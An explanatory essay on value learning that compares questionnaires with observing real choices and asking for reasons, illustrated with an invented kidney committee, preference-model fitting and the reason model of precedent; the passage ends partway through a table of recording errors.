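# Learning what people think is right: questionnaires compared with observing choices and asking for reasons

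## What are the two ways of finding out what people think is right?

Value learning is the attempt to build a machine's goals or constraints from evidence about what people value or think is right. Programmers can write down some norms in advance, which may be enough for a narrow task. But most human norms have exceptions that nobody has listed, and people often notice an exception only when a case comes up. To follow those norms, a machine therefore needs evidence of them, which has to come from what people say or what they do.

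In the questionnaire method, researchers describe scenarios to people and record their stated decisions, and sometimes their reasons. In observation and questioning, which some writers call "observation and interrogation", researchers watch people make real choices and ask them, in that setting, why they chose as they did.

Both methods can be used to find out people's normative judgements, meaning their judgements about what ought to be done. These differ from wishes and predictions. A doctor may think that the patient who has waited longest ought to get the next kidney, wish that it could go to a patient she has grown fond of, and predict that her colleagues will talk her into choosing a third patient. The word "values" obscures these differences. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, point out that it can mean what people happen to prefer or ethical principles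 that someone could reasonably defend, and that people come to know the two in different ways. They quote a 2015 proposal by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark with two options for giving machines human values: a system could infer a person's preferences by observing behaviour, or its designers could draw on how humans acquire ethical values. The first option yields preferences, and much of the disagreement between the two methods' defenders is about whether it also yields norms.

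### An invented kidney committee

In a hypothetical hospital, a committee of seven decides who receives each donor kidney. One kidney matches two patients. Ruth is 58, has waited six years and lives alone. Daniel is 41, has waited two years and is raising two children. The committee votes five to two for Daniel.

Real committees have less power than this invented one, which has the final say to keep the example simple. Kim, Lee and Diwan (2025) explain in *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees* that formulas now settle much of transplantation, such as the order of priority for livers and lungs. A committee of physicians, nurses and social workers still decides who is eligible for a transplant at all. Kim and colleagues trace such committees back to the "God Committee" of 1962, a panel in Seattle that chose which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis,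 and complain that hardly anyone has studied the selection process rigorously since.

Suppose a researcher wants to teach a machine the committee's norms. She could send the seven members a questionnaire. Many of its items would probably be pairwise comparisons, which ask which of two described options someone should choose. She might include some paradigm scenarios, cases she picks because each isolates or typifies a kind of moral conflict. For example, two patients might differ only in that one has waited longer and the other has children. The answers are stated judgements, which include both what people say is right and what they say they would do. These can differ, so it matters whether the question is "Who should get the kidney?" or "Whom would you choose?"

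Or she could sit in on the meetings for a year, note who gets each kidney, and ask the members about their votes. From the votes alone she could try to work out a revealed preference, a ranking of options inferred from choices with real consequences. Suppose the members all wrote on their questionnaires that waiting time should come first, but month after month they pass over the longest-waiting patient in favour of a parent. That would be a stated-revealed gap, a systematic difference between what people say and what their choices imply, so one surprising vote would not be enough to show it.

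A similar gap appears in actual kidney care. McDonnell, Idler and Wilk (2024), in *Exploring Early Barriers to Kidney Transplant*, interviewed 39 American dialysis professionals about how they refer patients for transplant evaluation. Most reported that they "refer all patients", but in practice they steered limited time, education and advocacy towards patients they thought of as "ideal". However, the researchers inferred this practice from the same interviews and did not observe staff at work.

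A factor is a feature of a case that counts for or against a decision. Daniel's children count in favour of giving him the kidney, and Ruth's six years of waiting count against it. A committee member's reason is the factor or set of factors that she takes to justify her decision despite whatever counts against it. Philosophers often use "reason" more loosely. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk in which Aleks Knoks defines a normative reason as any consideration that counts for or against an action or attitude, which is closer to a factor. The narrower sense is useful because it includes the weighing. A member who gives "his children" as her reason for choosing Daniel is also judging that they matter more than Ruth's longer wait.

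This is true only if she has given all her reasons. Suppose she would have voted for Ruth if Daniel had been 60. Then his age mattered too, and a machine that relied on her stated reasons might give the next kidney to a 60-year-old parent against her judgement. Completeness of reasons is the degree to which the reported reasons include every factor the decision depended on.

### Four kinds of evidence

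Comparisons of questionnaires with observation easily confuse two separate distinctions. The choice may be imagined or real, and the researcher may record only the decision or also the reasons for it. A questionnaire about imagined cases can ask for reasons, and a researcher observing real choices may record only the decisions.

Two studies of kidney allocation show that researchers can collect people's choices with or without their reasons. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had survey participants choose between pairs of hypothetical patients on ten occasions over two weeks, repeating some pairs to see whether the answers changed. They recorded the choices but not the reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, then interviewed 20 members of the American public about two of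 the pairs on which many people had changed their minds. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee, picked a patient and talked through the choice. These choices were also hypothetical, but the interviews revealed different reasons behind choices that might have looked alike. Some participants cared about time on the waiting list because it suggested urgency, some because it meant years of dialysis and suffering, and others because they thought it fair that those who had waited longest should go first.

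A questionnaire can also offer a fixed list of reasons. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) analyses a questionnaire about everyday situations, one of which begins with a queue machine breaking down at a post office. Respondents justify their actions using four set considerations, including the action's positive effect on others. The fixed list makes the answers easy to process, but respondents can't give a reason that isn't on it.

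Among studies of real choices with reasons, the closest to the invented example is *Decision making in liver transplant selection committees* (Volk, Biggins and colleagues, 2011). Volk and colleagues observed 63 committee meetings at four American transplant centres and interviewed 50 committee members. Economists commonly study the remaining combination, real choices without reasons, using records of what people bought and at what price.

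| | Bare decision | Decision with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Imagined choice** | Boerstler and colleagues: repeated choices between described kidney patients | Keswani and colleagues: choices between described kidney patients, with an interview about each |
| **Real choice** | Records of what shoppers bought at which prices | Volk and colleagues: observation of liver committee meetings, with interviews of members |

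The difference matters when judging which method is better. If an observer who interviews the committee learns more than a colleague who sends out a form asking only for votes, the reason may be the real stakes or the interviews. To tell which, someone would have to add a space for reasons to the form, or have the observer watch without asking questions.

Some evidence doesn't fit neatly into the table. *It's not necessarily science based*, a British study of heart and lung transplantation, reports interviews with nine surgeons and ten coordinators about how they decide whether to use the organs they are offered. The decisions were real, but the researchers had only the participants' later accounts of them. The participants still mentioned things that a form describing two patients would probably miss, such as working out of hours and the culture of a particular team. Neither is a factor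 in the sense above. The hour of the night, for example, can change a decision without counting for or against it. A machine that learned to be choosier about organs at three in the morning would be copying how surgeons behave without learning anything about what they think is right.

### Where the two approaches come from

Much of the first approach comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave acceptably towards people and other machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identifies 48 machine ethics systems that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. It uses an older division of the field into top-down designs, which start from ethical theory; bottom-up designs, which learn from data; and hybrids of the two.

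Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built an early system in the mid-2000s. Their website, Machine Ethics, describes the method in four steps: find cases where people generally agree on the right action, work out which features and duties matter in them, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and install the principle in a machine.

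Their first subject was a common dilemma in medicine. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the health-care worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. Three duties are relevant: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, and doing good. The Andersons gave each possible action a whole-number score from –2 to +2 for each duty, according to how badly it would violate the duty or how well it would satisfy it. Within these limits the dilemma had 18 possible cases. They gave a learning program four of them with the right answers, plus the same four with the two actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. The program started with the assumption that every action was preferable to every other, then narrowed that assumption until it fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

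It arrived at the rule that the worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. The rule gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases. The Andersons later used it in an advice program for medical staff and in a system that decides when to remind an elderly patient to take medication and when to alert a supervisor.

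The score of fourteen out of fourteen is less impressive than it sounds, because "correct" meant agreeing with answers that the Andersons had drawn from a discussion in a bioethics book and assumed most bioethicists would share. Still, this is recognisably the questionnaire method with experts as respondents, since a program looks for the principle behind verdicts on described cases and nobody observes nurses at the bedside. More recent work also relies on decided cases but takes its model from the courts. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) presents an approach, developed with John Horty and Eric Pacuit, based on common-law precedent, where earlier decisions constrain later ones. According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, one application the three researchers have in mind is a robot childminder.

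The central idea of the other approach, that people's preferences can be inferred from their choices without asking them, comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on people's purchases, because nobody can observe their satisfaction. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A over B. The inference requires her to be consistent, meaning that she would buy B on another day only if she could no longer afford A. Samuelson later called this idea "revealed preference". A later version of it in computer science is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goals that would explain someone's behaviour.

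A shopper's budget and the day's prices determine what else she could have bought. To infer a preference from the kidney committee's vote for Daniel, an observer likewise has to know who else was a match that morning. The observer could learn very little from a list of recipients alone. The "questioning" in observation and questioning comes from fieldwork of the kind that Volk and colleagues did with the standard methods of qualitative sociology, not from Samuelson.

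### Criteria for comparing the methods

Five questions seem worth asking about any such method. The first is which cases it can cover, because a machine will meet situations that its teachers never faced. The writer of a questionnaire can invent a rare case in a minute, while an observer may wait years for one. But the writer also decides what the description includes. Keswani and colleagues described each patient by six features. Members of a real selection committee may also weigh a patient's family support, longest period of sobriety or eagerness for treatment, and they interpret the same file differently from one another.

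Fidelity to conduct, the match between the evidence and what people do when something depends on their choice, is easy to leave out. *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024) lists nine requirements for software that would identify a user's moral theory and pass it on to a machine. For example, the software should classify people accurately and consistently, and the classification should hold beyond the test questions. None of the requirements concerns whether users live by the theory. That omission is defensible for Seakgwa's purpose, because the machine is supposed to follow the theory its user prefers. But a hospital that wanted a stand-in for an absent committee member would have to consider whether the member acts on the theory.

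The two methods can also be compared on normative authority, the degree to which the evidence supports a conclusion about what ought to be done. Observation seems weaker here because people's conduct reflects prejudice and fatigue that they would disown. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racism. But questionnaire results don't establish what is right either. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is a fact about people, and concluding from it that "Lying is unethical" requires a further premise. Surveying only experts, as the Andersons in effect did, doesn't help much if professional ethicists' intuitions are as open to bias as anyone else's, as research cited by Kim, Hooker and Donaldson suggests.

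We can judge whether people's reasons are complete only if someone has asked for them. When the learner sees only people's decisions, whether real or imagined, it has to guess which factors influenced them.

The last criterion is how much money and work each method takes, and the methods differ greatly. The Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should hit, drew millions of participants, as Seakgwa notes. Keswani and colleagues paid each of their 20 interviewees at least $20 and transcribed and coded every conversation. Volk and colleagues attended 63 meetings to study 68 people.

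## How does a questionnaire become a model of someone's norms?

Researchers usually choose the features that describe each case, build scenarios from them, ask people to choose between two options at a time, and then find the feature weights that best reproduce the answers. A machine can apply those weights to cases that no respondent saw.

### Choosing the features and the cases

In a kidney exchange, patients trade donors when their own donors are willing but incompatible, and a program works out which trades to make. Several sets of trades may give transplants to the same number of patients, so the program needs a way to break ties. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried using the moral judgements of people they recruited online.

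The researchers first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something that should count, behaviour affecting health (such as drinking) 53 times, and general health 44 times. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. Dependants came next with 18 mentions. The researchers kept only the top three attributes, so their model would have ignored Daniel's two children.

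They then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and a new group of 289 people judged all 28. With more attributes, nobody can judge every pair. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, patients had five attributes, each with four to six values. This allowed 5.76 million comparisons, so the researchers drew most of their cases at random.

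### Fitting the weights

The standard statistical tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each patient a score, usually by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing one patient over the other. If a respondent knows only how many years of life each patient would gain and how long each has waited, the formula is:

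ln [P(Daniel) ÷ P(Ruth)] = a × (Daniel's years gained − Ruth's) + b × (Daniel's years waited − Ruth's)

Suppose Daniel would gain 20 years and Ruth 10. As before, he has waited two years and she has waited six. If the respondent's weights are a = 0.12 and b = 0.20, the right-hand side is 0.12 × 10 + 0.20 × (−4) = 0.4. Converting that to a probability gives P(Daniel) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. If Ruth had waited eight years, the two features would cancel out and the probability would be 0.50. If she had waited six years but Daniel would gain 30, it would be about 0.83.

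The ratio of the weights is the part that resembles a norm. For this respondent, an extra year of waiting makes up for about 1.7 years of life gained. The size of the weights shows how consistently she applies that trade-off. Doubling both would leave the trade-off unchanged but raise the probability of choosing Daniel from 0.60 to 0.69.

Researchers have to infer the weights from the answers. A program tries different weights, calculates how probable they make each answer, and keeps the set that makes all the answers together most probable. If the respondent chose Daniel, the weights above gave that answer a probability of 0.60, while a = 0.05 with the same b would have given it only 0.43. One answer is weak evidence, but several dozen can narrow the weights down a lot.

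A probability of 0.60 is ambiguous, though. If all the answers come from one person, it means she wavers. If they come from a crowd, it could mean that everyone is firm, with six in ten choosing Daniel and four in ten choosing Ruth. The formula is the same in both cases, but a machine might reasonably treat one person's uncertainty differently from a disagreement between people.

Freedman and colleagues fitted their model to the answers of a group of people. The most preferred patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. In this version of the model, the probability of choosing the first over the second is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.236), or 81%. This doesn't imply that saving the first patient is four times as important, and the researchers warn against reading the scores that way.

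The researchers used the scores only to choose between sets of trades that tied for the largest possible number of transplants, because they had never asked anyone whether two favoured patients should come before three others. In simulations, the ordinary program found a match for about 62% of patients of every type. With the scores added, it matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured, and the difference mostly affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match. The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, and the results barely changed, so only the ranking mattered for breaking ties. They describe the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these scores in a real exchange.

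### What invented cases make possible

In a hospital's records, the patients who have waited longest may also be the oldest or the sickest, so an observer may be unable to tell which feature influenced the committee. An experimenter can vary each feature independently, so that long waits appear with large gains in life expectancy as often as with small ones. She can also give everyone the same 28 pairs of patients, so if two people answer differently, the difference can't come from the cases they saw.

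Invented cases can also describe situations that nobody could safely stage. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed and the player chose which of two groups would die. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, says that players saw 13 dilemmas per session. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Coverage was uneven, with 130 countries providing at least 100 responses each, according to MIT News.

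*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists the nine preferences the survey measured, including sparing the young over the elderly, more people over fewer, humans over pets, and people of higher social status over those of lower status. The measure for each is a difference in probabilities, such as how much more often players spared young characters than elderly ones.

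*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, one of the survey's creators, said its original purpose was purely descriptive. But Noothigattu's team, which included Awad, proposed automating decisions with the data, using 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. As *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) explains, a program would average everyone's weights, and a car facing a dilemma would use the averages to score each option and choose the one with the higher score. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses the data. It represents each country with 24 weights, which a program uses to answer 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas on the country's behalf.

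Using a model of people's choices to make decisions is hard to defend when the model includes a feature like social status. The game produced a weight for status because its designers had included status, and a player who thought cars should ignore it had no way to object. She could only choose based on other features, which would give her a status weight near zero to be averaged with everyone else's. Freedman and colleagues at least asked people first which features should count.

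### Answers as dispositions

The "soft ethics" questionnaire with the broken queue machine turns answers into a model differently. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. Respondents read 13 scenarios, say yes or no to an action in each, and rate from 1 to 5 how much each of four fixed considerations mattered: the effects on others, the effects on themselves, their own experience, and respect for the law.

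In *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, Donatella Donati and colleagues treat the answers as signs of dispositions. A person is altruistic if she would help when someone needed it, just as a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. They sort scenarios into 16 categories according to which of the four considerations are at issue, and apply a preference found in one scenario to its whole category. From the single answer that someone would help the post-office clerk, they would draw the broad conclusion that she is willing to help in any scenario where only the effects on others are at issue, however long the help takes.

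The method also needs a check that people's ratings make sense given their answers. If someone would steal fruit from a private park and says respect for the law weighed heavily, the check should discard the answer. Donati and colleagues specify what the check should do but assume it exists and leave building it for later. Their own example suggests that building it will be difficult. The check rejects a respondent who would help the clerk but rates the effects on others low, though she might have another reason to help, such as having once had that job.

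The wording is also a problem, because people may answer "Do I stop and help him?" by predicting what they would do instead of judging what they should do. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by asking who should get the kidney.

### Do people have fixed answers?

These methods assume that someone who chooses one patient over another today would make the same choice tomorrow. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* tests this in two studies, for which Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 and 82 people. Each of the ten sessions contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial, appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Many people dropped out, and the results cover only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

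On the easy pairs, people departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time or less. The paper's abstract reports a rate of around 10 to 18% for controversial pairs, although the separate results for the four pairs that really divided people range from about 10 to 14%. Someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their usual choice about 40% of the time, rather than 50%, because the usual choice is whichever came up more often. People differed widely on the controversial pairs, with some always making the same choice and others splitting their answers evenly.

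The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. This small gap is misleading because the models of different people used all of their sessions, and so were based on more data. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of the same respondent from different sessions still agreed only 88% of the time, so much of the apparent inconsistency comes from fitting a model to just 60 answers.

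People wavered most when the two patients' scores were close. This finding is partly circular, because the scores came from all of a participant's answers, including the ones that wavered. In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the scores from other pairs, and still found more wavering when the scores were close. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, since in Boerstler's second study people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice.

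People answer close calls least reliably, which complicates fitting weights because those pairs reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another. Easy pairs get steady answers but reveal little about these trade-offs.

### Noise, bias and repeated questions

Errors in the answers can be random (noise) or lean the same way each time (bias). A tired respondent who sometimes clicks on the wrong patient adds noise, which tends to shrink all the weights but leaves their ratio roughly intact. This makes her look less decided than she is. A respondent who favours patients like herself adds bias, which changes the ratio.

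In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated respondents who had known weights on five features and had to answer even when undecided. When undecided, some flipped a coin and others chose the candidate most like themselves. Choosing the most similar candidate pulled the fitted weights towards the respondent's own features in 35 of 40 runs, while coin flips pulled them in no consistent direction. Choosing with the fitted weights lost an average of 2.6% of the value at stake when respondents favoured people like themselves, and 0.5% when they flipped coins. But the worst losses in a single case were 39% and 21% respectively.

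Asking the same question several times reduces the effect of noise. Suppose someone's answer differs from her considered one 14% of the time, and these slips are independent of one another. Taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to about 5%, and the majority of five cuts it to about 2%. If her answers split evenly however often she is asked, the repetition shows that she has no settled answer.

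Repeating the questions does not reduce bias. A respondent who favours patients like herself will do so again next week, and the researcher will become more confident in the wrong weights. Good design can turn some biases into noise. If people tend to pick whoever appears on the left, shuffling the positions ensures that each patient benefits from that tendency equally often. But shuffling does not remove a respondent's sympathy for people her own age.

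Averaging repeated answers also causes problems when people change their minds, because the average may be a view the person never held. In the follow-up study, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and their choices alone don't show why. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been getting tired, in which case a machine should probably learn from their earlier answers, or working out what they really thought, in which case it should learn from the later ones.

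An easier remedy may be to let people say that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 transcripts from the kidney interviews. In their simulations, allowing "undecided" as an answer made learning much faster. In one typical setting, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 with the option and 0.16 without it, on a scale that runs to 2. The simulated respondents reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real ones might use the option to avoid thinking.

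### What a fixed list of features leaves out

A model can't give weight to anything the descriptions omit. Freedman and colleagues deliberately left out race so that the program couldn't learn to use it, though they admitted that subtler forms of bias could remain. Other omissions are unintentional. For example, if every patient described is either 30 or 70, the answers don't show whether respondents consider a 50-year-old young.

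A longer list still wouldn't capture norms about the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a committee member thinks that over a year, parents and people without children should each get a fair share of the kidneys. Whether Daniel should get this one then depends on who got the others, and the question doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si give an example of how such a norm can have no effect on the data. A respondent cares mostly about equality between two people and slightly about family. With nothing known about the other decisions, equality gives her equal reason to choose either person, so only the family preference affects her answers. The rule fitted to those answers gives everything to her relative. Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover a norm of this kind from pairwise choices alone, because the answers are the same whether or not the respondent holds it.

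### Rules of thumb instead of weights

The weighted sum assumes that a third child adds as much to a patient's claim as the first, and that years gained count the same whatever else is true of the patient. Many people don't seem to reason that way. In the kidney interviews, some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and others simply counted how many features favoured each patient.

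Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for such rules of thumb. The model first transforms each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a cutoff or giving each extra unit less weight than the last. The transformation can also depend on another feature. The model then combines the results and compares the two patients.

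They fitted the model to the answers of 55 of Boerstler's participants. In the model fitted to one participant, P4, having any children mattered much more than how many, and years of life gained counted only when the patient had no children. A weighted sum showed neither pattern. Yet the new model predicted 78% of P4's choices correctly and the weighted sum 76%, a difference well within the margin of error. Across participants, the best version of the new model scored 90% in both of Boerstler's studies, while the weighted sum scored 90% and 89%.

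So the case for the new model rests mainly on its explanations, which are hard to check. Cousins and colleagues programmed simulated decision-makers to use cutoffs, and the model recovered their rules, which shows that it can find a rule of thumb when there is one. It is less certain that P4 used the rule the model found.

The choice of model could still matter a great deal for new cases. The study that included P4 never described a patient with more than two children. Within that range, a weight of 0.5 per child and a flat bonus of 0.8 for having any children would give fairly similar predictions. But if one patient has one child and an otherwise identical patient has five, the first model gives the parent of five an 88% chance of being chosen, and the second gives 50%.

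## What does a stated reason add to a decision, and what if it is incomplete?

The respondent could have settled which of those two models to trust by saying, "I care whether a patient has children, not how many." A learner would then have known that five children count for no more than one. But the learner would still need a way to work out what a reason given in one case implies for others. Judges in common-law countries face this problem whenever an earlier ruling bears on a new case with different facts. Logicians who study precedent have described precisely how a judge's reasons could constrain later decisions.

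### The reason model

The philosopher John Horty developed the reason model of precedent, drawing on earlier work by the legal theorist Grant Lamond, and presents it at book length in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out a compact version in which each case consists of facts, an outcome and a reason. The facts are a set of factors, each favouring one side. The outcome is the side that won. The reason is the factor or factors favouring the winner that the court cites to justify its decision.

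A court's two sides are the plaintiff and the defendant. For the kidney committee, they can be the newer patient and the one who has waited longer. Suppose the committee chooses Daniel and explains that he would gain more years of life. The record of the case is then:

- **Facts:** larger gain and dependants (for Daniel), longer wait (for Ruth)
- **Outcome:** Daniel
- **Reason:** larger gain

The committee knew how long Ruth had waited and still thought Daniel's gain was enough reason to choose him, so gain outranks waiting. Under the model's assumption that an extra factor on a patient's side never weakens that patient's claim, gain and dependants together also outrank waiting. In general, one decision shows that a set of factors V outranks an opposing set U if V contains the whole reason and every factor in U was present in the case.

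Later decisions must not contradict these priorities. Suppose that next month two patients without dependants differ only in that the newer one would gain more years and the other has waited longer. To choose the one who has waited longer, the committee would have to cite the wait, which would rank waiting above gain. It has already ranked gain above waiting, so it must choose the newer patient.

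A later court has more freedom when the side that lost the earlier case has something new in its favour. In Mullins's example, an airline refuses to let a passenger bring a pet crocodile on board, and a court has to decide whether this was discrimination. The crocodile is on a leash or in a cage, which favours the passenger, but it poses a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. The court finds for the airline because of the risk. Another passenger then sues over a dog that is also restrained and also poses a risk, but is the passenger's assistance animal. The crocodile ruling ranked risk above restraint, so the court can't find for this passenger just because the dog is restrained. It can do so because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor that was absent from the crocodile case.

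Lawyers call this distinguishing the earlier case. The crocodile ruling stands, and the dog ruling adds the priority that being an assistance animal outranks the risk. The kidney committee's statement about gain allows exceptions in the same way. Gain must outweigh waiting time in every later case where a longer wait is the only factor favouring the other patient, but another factor in that patient's favour could justify a different choice.

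### What a learner can conclude without a reason

If the committee had announced only that Daniel would get the kidney, a learner could not tell whether his gain would have been enough if he had no children. The learner would then have to use what Horty calls the result model, which uses only the facts and the outcome. Under this model, an earlier decision settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it has every factor that favoured the winner before and no new opposing factors.

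Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that this is the same as applying the reason model with every favourable factor included in the reason. The vote for Daniel shows that gain and dependants together outrank waiting, but not whether either would do so alone.

A stated reason can make a decision apply to more future cases. Suppose Daniel also had a closer tissue match and had never missed an appointment, so that four factors favoured him over Ruth's longer wait. A newer patient in a later case could have any of 16 combinations of those factors. The vote alone settles only the combination with all four. If the committee says it chose Daniel for his gain, its decision settles all eight combinations that include gain. Each favourable factor the committee leaves out of its reason doubles the number of combinations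 settled, which is useful if the committee left it out because it didn't matter.

Learners sometimes have to manage without reasons. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, tested the result model on 201 American court rulings about whether the police had sufficient grounds to prolong a traffic stop on suspicion of drugs. Their strictest version gave an answer only if at least one earlier ruling applied and all those that applied agreed. It answered 69% of the test cases and scored 0.84 on them, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. A standard machine-learning method that answered every case scored 0.74. The comparison favors the strict version because it could skip the difficult cases. When the researchers filled in its missing answers with the more common outcome, its score fell to 0.73.

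Some of the rulings also contradicted one another. Courts had sided with the police in some cases where the only recorded factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, but against them in others with that factor and further grounds for suspicion. Morello and colleagues think this is partly because the factor covers both a strong smell of marijuana and syringes, and courts tended to find syringes less convincing. Similarly, if the kidney committee's records listed only "dependants", they would not distinguish a patient with a newborn from one whose teenager is about to leave home, and the learner might mistake a sensible distinction for a contradiction.

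### Teaching a machine case by case

In the precedent-based approach that Canavotto presents, people would build up a machine's norms through separate decisions, each made in particular circumstances. She calls the resulting body of norms "piecemeal" and "distributed". For instance, in a household with a robot childminder, a mother might let her daughter stay up on a school night because the girl's grandmother is visiting. The robot would record that a visit from the grandmother outranks a school night. On the next such visit, the father would have to allow the late bedtime or point to something new, perhaps that the girl has a cold. The parents never have to write a complete bedtime rule or even agree on one.

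This approach is meant to combine the flexibility of learning from examples with norms that people can read. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, citing Canavotto and Horty, write that the main drawback of systems that learn entirely from data is that nobody can be sure what norms they have learned. A robot that stores priorities can at least show its owners that it ranks family visits above school nights, and which evening it learned this from.

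In Alcaraz and colleagues' own method, programmers list the considerations for and against each action instead of asking people for reasons. A program then searches for numerical weights that reproduce the right verdicts in a set of known cases. In one of their examples, you have promised your mother you will eat a slice of cake, but your hungry niece would like it, and she stole a toy that morning. With numerical weights, several minor considerations can together outweigh a major one, even if nobody has judged that combination. The reason model leaves such a case open until someone decides it, which makes the model more cautious but means people have to answer more questions.

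Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a working program using Horty's logic of default rules rather than his model of precedent. A default rule connects a fact to an obligation that holds unless something more important overrides it. The program controls a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walking on the bridge sometimes fall into the water and will drown unless the robot rescues them.

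At first the robot may have no rule about people in the water, so it continues its delivery while someone drowns. A "moral judge" then tells the robot that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule to rescue anyone in the water. It may also have a rule against pushing people off the bridge. If someone is blocking the only way to a drowning person, the robot can't obey both rules, and the judge's feedback can teach it which one takes priority. The robot applies the new rule or priority wherever it meets the same morally relevant facts.

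The robot learns more from this kind of feedback than from a penalty for the drowning. A penalty shows only that something went wrong, and the robot would have to find out by trial and error whether the problem was its route, its speed or the person in the water. In the experiments, however, the moral judge was another program with fixed rules. The results show that the robot can learn from clear and consistent feedback, but feedback from people may be neither. Suppose a person tells the robot to put rescue first when three people are drowning and one is standing in the way on the bridge. If the robot's list of relevant facts includes only that someone is in the water and someone is on the bridge, it will learn to push a person in even when only one other person is drowning.

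### When the record leaves something out

The kidney committee could mislead a machine in the same way. Suppose the members chose Daniel because of his larger gain and his children together, and neither would have been enough alone, but the secretary wrote down only "larger gain". The machine would conclude from the note that gain alone outranks waiting, when it should conclude that gain and dependants together do.

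The error makes no difference as long as the newer patients have children. But when one of them doesn't, the learner treats the case as settled and gives that patient the kidney, although the committee has never decided whether gain alone is enough. With four factors, the full reason settles four of the 16 combinations, while the incomplete one seems to settle eight. The committee might have chosen the same patient in some of the extra four, but the learner has no grounds for assuming so. Each necessary factor missing from the reason doubles the number of combinations that appear settled.

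A missing supporting factor can also be one that makes another factor matter more. Perhaps the committee cared so much about Daniel's children because their mother had died. Alcaraz and colleagues call such a fact an amplifier, because it increases the weight of a reason without being a reason itself. A learner that knows only about the children will give them as much weight in every parent's case, even when the other parent is alive.

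If the record leaves out an opposing factor, the learner instead concludes too little from the decision. Suppose Ruth once gave a kidney to her brother, and the committee weighed this carefully before choosing Daniel for his gain. Its decision then shows that gain outranks a long wait and a past donation combined. If the record mentions only the wait, the learner concludes only that gain outranks waiting. When another past donor competes with a patient who would gain more, the learner treats the donation as a new factor and the case as open, although the committee has already faced that conflict. Each missing opposing factor halves the number of combinations of opposing factors that the learner can treat as settled.

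The record can also contain factors that had no influence. The four possible errors follow from the rule for deriving priorities:

| Error in the record | Example | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| The reason omits a supporting factor that mattered | "Gain" when the members meant "gain and dependants" | Concludes too much |
| The reason includes a supporting factor that didn't matter | "Gain and dependants" when gain was enough | Concludes too little |
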